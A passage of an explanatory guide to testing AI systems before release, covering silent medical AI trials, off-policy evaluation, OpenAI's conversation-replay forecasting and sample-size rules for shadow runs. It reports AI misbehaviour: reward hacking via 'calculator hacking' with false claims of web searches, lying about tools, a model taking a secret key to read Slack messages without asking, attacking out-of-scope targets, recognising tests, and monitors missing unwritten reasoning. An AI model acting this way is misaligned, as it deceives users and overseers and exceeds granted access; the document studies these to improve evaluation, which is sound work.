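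The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The third possible cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Putting the new images through the same cropping and adjustment steps had not removed the difference. When the team also saved them as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85 with age and side included and 0.84 without them, so almost all of the improvement came from the file format.

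The team then retrained the model on the original data plus the first trial's data, and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91, or 0.92 from the images alone. This is better evidence than the 0.85, which was measured on the same data the team had used to find the repair.

| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Other kidneys wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
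| Random fifth of the original data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial, images saved as JPEGs | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

The retrained model ranked kidneys slightly better than the original, but the last column shows that it raised more false alarms at the threshold in use, which AUROC doesn't reflect. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what they lead to, which a silent trial can't measure.

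A test on archived images would probably have missed the problem, because the archive held the JPEGs. An agent that reads customers' emails could fail in the same way if it was trained on plain-text tickets and the live ones arrive with signatures and quoted replies. Saving the exact input the agent received, along with a link to the original record, helps evaluators find such differences.

The Toronto figures have a weakness unrelated to file format, because the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve it. As Kwong and colleagues acknowledge, whether a patient has surgery depends on families' preferences, surgeons' judgement and guidelines that change over time. The AUROC therefore measures how well the model predicts what surgeons will do, and any obstruction it found that the surgeons missed would have counted as an error.

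### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Outcomes can't fully replace judgement in scoring the agent's proposals, because the operators see the result of only one decision in each case, the one the staff made. The customer who received $30 for the kettle was satisfied, but nobody knows whether $15 would have satisfied them too. An outcome is always evidence about the staff's decision, but it is evidence about the agent's proposal only when the two agreed. The operators most need to know about the agent in the cases where they differed.

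Even a plain prediction can be hard to check, because treatment can prevent the event that a system correctly predicted. For example, a warning system might flag 100 patients as likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection, 60 of whom would do so without treatment. Their doctors can't see the flags, but they recognise many of the same patients as at risk and treat them in time to prevent 40 cases. The hospital then records 20 cases of shock, so the system appears to have been right 20% of the time instead of 60%. The same system would score higher in a hospital where doctors were slower to treat these patients.

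Retraining the system on those records could make it dangerous. If doctors always treat patients who have the most obvious symptoms, few of those patients go into shock, and the system may learn that obvious symptoms mean a low risk of shock.

Counting every treated patient as a correct warning would again reward the system for predicting the doctors' decisions, because doctors also treat people who would have been fine. It is better to use an outcome that the incumbent's decision can't change. A blood sample taken before treatment can show whether the patient had an infection. If the shop asks for the kettle back, an inspection can show whether it was cracked, whatever the customer was paid. Where no such outcome exists, blind reviewers have to estimate what would have happened, and the evaluators should label the result as an estimate.

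In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay in hospital for up to three days or for longer. The model ran silently at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London for six months, on 1,052 admissions, and the evaluators could check every prediction once the child had gone home. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 88% in the earlier test on past records. Rigny and colleagues call the two results consistent, but the error rate rose from 12% to 22%, which is a large change for a ward planning its beds.

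In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system in shadow mode in Greater Manchester on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals wanted to know which of them should move an X-ray to the front of the queue. The team had no time to follow the patients and learn their outcomes, so they assumed that 1% of the patients, or 138, had a cancer visible on the X-ray. They measured how many cancers the system caught on a separate set of 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer.

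With the final choice of 32 abnormalities, the system flagged 96% of the confirmed cancers and 22% of the X-rays in the shadow run. Assuming that 1% of patients had cancer, the team estimated that the system wrongly flagged 21% of those without it. That estimate would be nearly the same if the true cancer rate were 0.5% or 2%, but the share of flagged patients who really have cancer would change from about 4% to about 2% at the lower rate or 9% at the higher one. The team also estimated that 99.95% of unflagged patients would be free of detectable cancer. A system that flagged nobody would score 99% on this measure, because only 1% of patients are assumed to have cancer.

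The confirmed cancers also came only from patients whose original radiology report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up. This suits the study's purpose of getting suspicious X-rays read sooner. But it means the 96% covers only cancers where people had already noticed something, so the study can't show whether the system would catch the ones they missed.

### Reweighting the incumbent's record

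Staff don't all handle the same kind of request in the same way, and this gives evaluators another option. If some of them ask for a photograph before paying and others don't, the log contains real results for both choices. Evaluators can give more weight to the cases in which a person happened to do what the agent would have done. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions, including the unwritten habits of a team. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the standard formula, known as importance weighting or inverse propensity scoring:

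V(agent) = (1/n) × Σ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

- n is the number of cases in the log, and Σ means adding up over all of them.
- xᵢ is what the log recorded about case i before anyone decided.
- aᵢ is the action the incumbent took.
- rᵢ is the result, expressed as a number.
- π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the incumbent takes this action in a case like this.
- π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the agent would.
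- V(agent) is the estimated average result if the agent had made the decisions.

For example, staff might ask for a photograph in 200 of 1,000 similar requests and pay at once in the other 800. The result is 1 if a case closes without a dispute and 0 if it doesn't, and 150 of the 200 photograph cases close without one. The agent would always ask for a photograph, so each of the 200 cases gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each of the 800 gets 0/0.8 = 0. The estimate is (150 × 5)/1,000, or 75%.

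Here the formula only gives the success rate among the 200 cases, which can be calculated directly. It becomes useful when there are many kinds of request and the staff's habits differ by kind.

The estimate can be wrong if staff chose for reasons missing from the log. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) states the usual assumption that the choice depended only on the recorded facts and on chance. If staff ask for photographs mainly when a customer sounds dishonest on the phone, dishonest customers will be overrepresented in the 200 cases, and the agent will look worse than it is. The assumption is safer where chance decides who handles a request. If tickets go to whichever employee is free, and one employee asks for photographs much more often than another, most of the variation in who gets asked has little to do with the customer.

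Rare actions make the estimate unstable. If staff had asked for a photograph in only 10 of the 1,000 cases, each would have a weight of 100, and one extra dispute would lower the estimate by 10 percentage points. The problem is worse for tasks with many steps. If staff take the agent's preferred action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one case in 1,000 will follow the agent's path to the end, and the estimate for all 1,000 will depend on that case.

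#### Actions the incumbent never takes

If staff never ask for a photograph, the method fails completely. The agent would have acted differently in every logged case, so every weight is 0 and, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes, so is the estimate. The result is the same whether the agent's approach would have settled every case or none.

The error is more dangerous when the records lack only some of the agent's actions, because the estimate looks reasonable. Suppose the agent would pay at once in 70% of cases, of which 90% would close without a dispute, and ask for a photograph in the other 30%, of which 75% would. Its true success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 86%. If staff never ask for photographs, the second term disappears and the formula gives 63%. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the average shortfall always equals the part of the agent's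 result that would come from actions the incumbent never takes.

When the results are costs, the error makes the agent look better than it is. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with results between −1 and 0, where a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's actions never appear in the log, the sum can leave out their costs, and the bad policy may look as good as the good one. An agent that proposes expensive new actions could therefore appear cheap to the shop. More data doesn't help because, as *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains, the log contains no information about the results of actions that nobody chose.

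Fixed rules create many such gaps. If the shop's policy requires a manager to approve every refund over $100, the log can't show what happens when someone pays $150 immediately. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses: forbidding the agent to take actions missing from the log, predicting the missing results from similar cases, and considering only agents that rarely take such actions. The last worked particularly well in their experiments. But an operator may want an agent because it does something new, and then only a limited live test can directly show how well that works.

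#### A check against live results

Meta has compared estimates of this kind with results from real users. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes five candidate programs for choosing which advertisement to show. Each ran in shadow mode, so the company knew which advertisements it would have picked. Each also served a share of live traffic, which gave its true click rate. The team then tried to identify the best of the five from logged data, using 50 random subsamples.

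Importance weighting picked the right candidate in 24% of the subsamples, compared with 20% for random guessing. The log had not recorded the probabilities that the formula needs, so the team had to estimate them, as would a shop that logs tickets in the ordinary way. The best method, which combined a model that predicts clicks with a weighted correction from the log, was right in 44%. The candidates were also so close that importance weighting put them in the wrong order even though it misjudged click rates by only about 4% on average. Malmir and colleagues concluded that the company should decide between these candidates with a live A/B test.

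They also propose a way to tell when a live test is necessary. For each candidate, evaluators estimate the share of its choices that the log covers poorly or not at all. If results range from 0 to 1, a share of 5% means that the estimate of the candidate's average result could be off by up to 5 percentage points, however long the log is. An operator choosing between two such candidates could therefore pick one that is up to 10 points worse than the other. If the operator can't accept a loss that large, the log isn't enough to choose between them, and a live test is necessary. A shop could calculate the same share from a shadow run by counting how many of the system's proposals are actions that staff never take in similar cases. Blind reviewers can still judge whether those proposals were sensible, but the log has no results to confirm their judgment.

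### What published silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for studies published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was clinically true for the patients, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also reported relatively little about how staff would work with the system or whether anyone had consulted them.

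*Nature Health* published the review in 2026. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, says that some trials used measures with no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A count of published articles can't show how hospitals run unpublished trials, which may well be less thorough.

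El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, looked more broadly at what happens to medical AI after development and found only 18 studies that met their criteria. Silent evaluations were one of five groups of studies. Direct evidence from systems in live use was scarce and came mostly from radiology and wealthy countries, so researchers can rarely compare a silent trial's score with the same system's later performance.

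No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, but Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is trying to write some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, worked on the Toronto kidney trial. Several others from that trial, including Lauren Erdman and Anna Goldenberg, joined her in writing the 2025 paper that argues for testing medical AI locally. McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool. If that happens, the guidelines will need to specify how a hospital establishes the right answer. Otherwise, a hospital could meet the requirement by reporting how often the tool agreed with its doctors.

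## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

In a method it calls Deployment Simulation, OpenAI runs an unreleased model on past conversations to forecast how often it will misbehave, then checks the forecast against real use after release. Few silent trials include this comparison.

### When replay can replace a live run

Suppose the company behind the refund agent's language model releases a new version, and the shop has to decide whether to switch. The shop could run the new version in shadow mode for a month, or run last month's tickets through it in an afternoon. Both methods use real tickets, and no customer sees the results. Replay also lets the shop remove names before the model receives the tickets, and test three versions on the same cases.

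Replaying old tickets doesn't test how the new version handles current inputs or live timing. Last month's tickets won't mention a kettle recall that began yesterday. Recorded tickets can also wait indefinitely, so the test won't reveal whether the new version is too slow at busy times. Customers don't respond to the new version's replies in either a replay or a live shadow run.

Replay can therefore replace a live run when the record holds everything the system would have seen, the mix of requests changes slowly and speed matters little. Ordinary chat comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but air traffic control doesn't, because radar data must be processed by a deadline. Replay can also miss faults in a live feed, such as the change of image format in the Toronto kidney trial.

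### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
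2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the grader (another language model, which labels the replies), and calculate how often each kind occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

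For example, a user might ask for a cake recipe, then for a version without eggs, and then complain that the cake was dry. If the second message is randomly selected, the candidate reads the first request, the old model's recipe and the second request, then writes its own answer. The complaint must be removed because it is about a recipe the candidate didn't write.

The fifth step works only if the measurements stay the same. OpenAI changed its set-up considerably after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, reports that the company could no longer check those forecasts fairly.

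Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished work.

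The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest evidence, because the team registered them publicly before seeing the outcome. The team filed a first set on March 6, 2026. After the model came out, the team improved the simulation and filed a revised set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It then found two mistakes in the figures used to check the forecasts. Correcting them made the method look worse, and the paper reports the corrected figures.

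### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual test relies on "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The team compared replay with this test on nine kinds of disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

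Those 13 changes cover three releases, and only four belong to GPT-5.4. Replay predicted all four correctly. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. With the smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts were right in 16, a much narrower lead.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table shows five of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

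| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the last two rows, replay predicted a fall and the rate rose.

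The simplest alternative to replay is to assume that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. Replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on the overall measure the team had registered. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasize the categories with larger changes, which matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. A forecast of a large rise is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it isn't reliable enough to provide a precise figure.

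To find out where the errors came from, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what the model had originally done. Chance aside, any difference had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the replay used different software from the live service, and has since fixed this. When OpenAI repeated the check with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what developers or users intend).

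This check is probably the most useful part of the method for other operators to copy. Before the shop replays its tickets through a new version, it can replay them through the current one and see whether the decisions match those in its records. If they don't, the replay is faulty, and the shop can't trust its results for the new version.

Using the newest conversations also seems better than using a long history. In OpenAI's data, rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those months, which may explain some of the variation.

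OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million of them, however serious it is.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour. It used its web browsing tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The behaviour, which OpenAI was not tracking at the time, ended up with the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

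When the team later replayed GPT-5's conversations through GPT-5.1, an automated search of the replies found calculator hacking. The replay could reveal this behavior even if the old conversations contained no examples of it, as long as they included ordinary questions that gave GPT-5.1 the opportunity. A test written for known faults might never include such questions.

OpenAI discovered calculator hacking in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the discovery is only limited evidence that the search would find something rare or well hidden. The 21-fold error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was also for calculator hacking, so replay could reveal the behaviour and still produce a badly wrong estimate of its frequency.

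### Coding agents and simulated tools

A chat model can often reply from the conversation alone. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, and by the time of the replay the files have changed. Giving an unreleased model the live files could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. So OpenAI uses another language model to write the responses that the tools would have given. This simulator can draw on:

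- the original run, so that a repeated call gets the same result, including any failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

Reproducing the original tool failures matters because models often misbehave when a tool breaks unexpectedly. The original run becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from the old model's.

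To check realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one half the time. GPT-5.4 chose it in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had them all. The tasks came from a set of about 120,000 that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents.

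The 49.5% figure depends on the judge as well as the simulator, and the team had tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds. In two later tests, OpenAI used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the simulated run about 42% of the time. The models under test had also changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the newer judge could evidently sometimes distinguish simulated runs from real ones.

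A replay is better judged by how well it predicts real behaviour than by how real it looks. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of internal use showed a rise of similar size. This is encouraging, but the forecast wasn't based purely on the old model's work, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

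OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison from September, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

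Comparing the two models on the same replay is more reliable than relying on either rate alone, because many of the set-up's faults cancel out. But the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

### Whether the model recognises a test

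Good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check for misaligned behaviour. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

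Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to the model, asked to classify the conversation, label it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, 0% in tests of ability |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it (metagaming) | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

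Ordinary tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations mistaken for tests came largely from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Models identified the conversation as a test slightly less often in replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or a file has changed since they last looked, and a replay without simulated tools contains fewer such surprises.

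For coding agents, the gap is larger and in the opposite direction. In the September replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. OpenAI then compared Astra and Sol only on tasks where neither had shown any awareness. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This suggests that awareness of the test did not cause the difference, provided that the models wrote down their suspicions.

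Operators of any shadow run can make the same comparisons. A live run's inputs are real and current, so they should contain few clues that it is a test, but an interceptor's made-up responses may be easy to spot. It makes sense to measure how often the system shows signs of recognizing a test in the same way in the shadow log and in records from normal service. The target is the rate in normal service, which may be above zero because customers test chatbots too. If the rate is much higher in the shadow log, evaluators should score the cases with and without signs of recognition separately. If the system's reasoning isn't available, they can ask another copy of the model to distinguish shadow records from real ones. If the copy can do this easily, the original might have done so too.

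### The same method with public data

OpenAI can't give its users' conversations to outside researchers, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

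Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Although the WildChat conversations are old and mostly short, they elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real-world rate.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the team hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew more in some categories, roughly tripling for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as a fact.

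Replaying WildChat conversations works much less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, and the errors for those six were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this, because both methods may mainly detect everyday failings such as made-up facts. They also say that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but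 it is also an OpenAI model.

A researcher or regulator with ordinary paid access can compare chatbots on common failings and check whether a company's published rates are roughly plausible. The method may work less well for other companies' models than for OpenAI's, because it has been tested against real use only on OpenAI's models and WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT. A business choosing a model for its own customers is better placed than a researcher or regulator, because its past tickets will resemble its future ones more closely than WildChat does.

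### Old turns and single replies

In replay, the old model has written every earlier reply in the conversation. If GPT-5.2 tended to give short answers, its users will have asked follow-up questions that GPT-5.4's users might not need to ask. This mismatch did little harm to the forecasts between such similar models, as the 2.5-fold figure shows. A model with new abilities would be harder to forecast, because people would ask it for things nobody asked of the old one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming their results would hold for such a model.

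The candidate also writes only one reply, so the test misses errors that grow from one exchange to the next. Coding agents are a partial exception because one reply can include many tool calls, and the agent has to deal with the simulated results of each. The replay still stops before the user's next message.

In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates. That result may not apply to every kind of harm. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000 replies, about three times the forecast of 11. Such reliance could plausibly build up over a long conversation, although the figures don't show that this caused the underestimate. OpenAI runs a separate test for emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental health risks, in which a simulated user has a long conversation with the model.

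## How long to observe

A replay can process a month of tickets in an afternoon, but a live shadow run has to wait for cases to arrive. The number of cases it needs depends mainly on how rare a failure the operators want to rule out. About a thousand cases may show whether the refund agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes than the staff, but ruling out a mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases takes tens of thousands.

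### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has a chance p of a serious failure in each case, and the cases are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

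p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean cases, the true failure rate could still plausibly be 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean cases.

If the agent fails once, the shop needs more cases to show that the failure rate is below its target. With n cases and a failure rate of p, the expected number of failures is m = n × p, and the chance of seeing no more than one is about e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). That chance falls to 5% when m is 4.74, so a target of 1 in 10,000 requires about 47,000 cases.

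| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

Even an agent ten times better than the target fails the shortest test about one time in four. An operator who can wait longer should therefore plan for 47,000 cases and allow one failure.

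For small samples, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the 90% version to plan a drug trial. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the trial can rule out a rate of 31% but not 25%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

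Comparing the agent with the staff takes fewer cases, because both handle the same requests and only the disagreements matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the agent alone was right in 50 and the staff alone in 20. The 95% range for the agent's lead of 30 cases is about 14 to 46, so 1,000 cases are enough to show that the agent makes fewer mistakes overall than the staff, but they provide almost no evidence about a mistake that happens once in 10,000 requests.

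### What counts as a case

The n in these formulas is the number of cases that someone has judged. If the shop logs 30,000 requests and reviewers examine 2,000, all clean, the upper bound is 1 in 667. Reviewers also miss failures. If they notice only half of the serious ones, 30,000 apparently clean cases give the same upper bound as 15,000 clean cases reviewed perfectly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before relying on a count of zero.

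It also matters what counts as one case. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a car's safety monitor, rather than each camera frame, and add that even successive decisions are only approximately independent. For the refund agent, the natural unit is a whole request, even if handling it takes 20 tool calls.

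Requests can also resemble each other. A bad batch of kettles might produce 50 similar complaints, and an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same result. With groups of m cases, the number of independent cases that the data are worth is roughly

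effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 10,000 cases in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so they are equivalent to about 1,700 independent cases. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 570, instead of the 1 in 3,300 that 10,000 independent cases would give.

| Cases | Groups | Cases per group | Worth in independent cases (ρ = 0.1) |
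|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 7,100 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |

Collecting ten times as many cases from the same 200 groups adds very little evidence, so it is more useful to observe new products, customers and weeks. Operators can't estimate the correlation between failures from a log with no failures. They can estimate it from minor errors instead, or make the most cautious assumption and count each group as one case.

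When a log contains some failures, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in the failure rate by resampling whole groups of related cases. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, derives many test cases from 76 source tasks. It draws 5,000 random samples of 76 tasks each, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the failure rates for each sample. Whenever a task is drawn, all its cases are included. This method doesn't work for a log with no failures, because every resample would also have a failure rate of zero.

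A longer clean record can be less convincing when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. In one analysis in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), further failure-free tests eventually lowered the assessor's confidence in the software. A plausible reason is that repeating one easy test would also produce a very long clean record.

### Quotas instead of days

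Thirty days in shadow mode is a less thorough test than it sounds, because the agent will spend most of that time on easy cases. The table assumes that the shop receives 1,000 independent requests a day, that reviewers judge them all and that the agent makes no serious mistake. The targets are stricter for larger refunds because mistakes on them cost more.

| Refund | Requests per day | Upper bound after 30 clean days | Target | Clean days needed |
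|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 950 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 48 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 2,000 | 125 |
| Over $1,000 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 (41 years) |

The agent has 30,000 clean cases overall, but it could still be getting one in 20 large refunds badly wrong. It is better to set a quota for each kind of case and observe until each quota is full. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, likewise applies the rule of three to age and sex groups separately.

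Quotas also let reviewers judge a random sample of 3,000 of the 28,500 small refunds and spend the rest of their time on the large ones. No shadow run will fill the quota for large refunds, but the shop can replay some from its archive or write test cases. If there are still too few, the shop doesn't have the statistical evidence to justify letting the agent pay large refunds on its own.

A quota that fills in three days might miss weekends and the January returns, so each quota also needs a minimum observation period that covers the known cycles. Having more quotas also gives an agent more chances to pass one by luck. If its failure rate is exactly at the limit in ten kinds of case, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. To keep that chance near 5%, the shop has to test each quota at 99.5% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3.

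Reviewers should also record what kind of mistake each failure was, because wrongly paying a claim and wrongly refusing one have different consequences. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log records only that a failure occurred, even an analysis meant to be cautious can make software look safer than it is.

### Checking early and often

An operator who looks at the results every Friday and stops when they look good will pass too many bad agents. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which gives it a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-case test. If the operator responds to a single failure by extending the run to 47,000 cases, the agent's overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%. Extending the run again to 63,000 cases, with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4%.

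Restarting the count after each failure is worse, because the same agent will always pass eventually. A long enough run will contain 30,000 clean cases in a row, and reaching that point takes about 190,000 cases on average.

A sequential test lets the operator check after every case without this bias. One version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, works like this:

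1. Before the run, choose an unacceptable failure rate, such as 1 in 10,000, and a good one, such as 1 in 100,000.
2. Start a score at 1. After each clean case, multiply it by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009. After each failure, divide it by 10.
3. Pass the agent if the score reaches 20.

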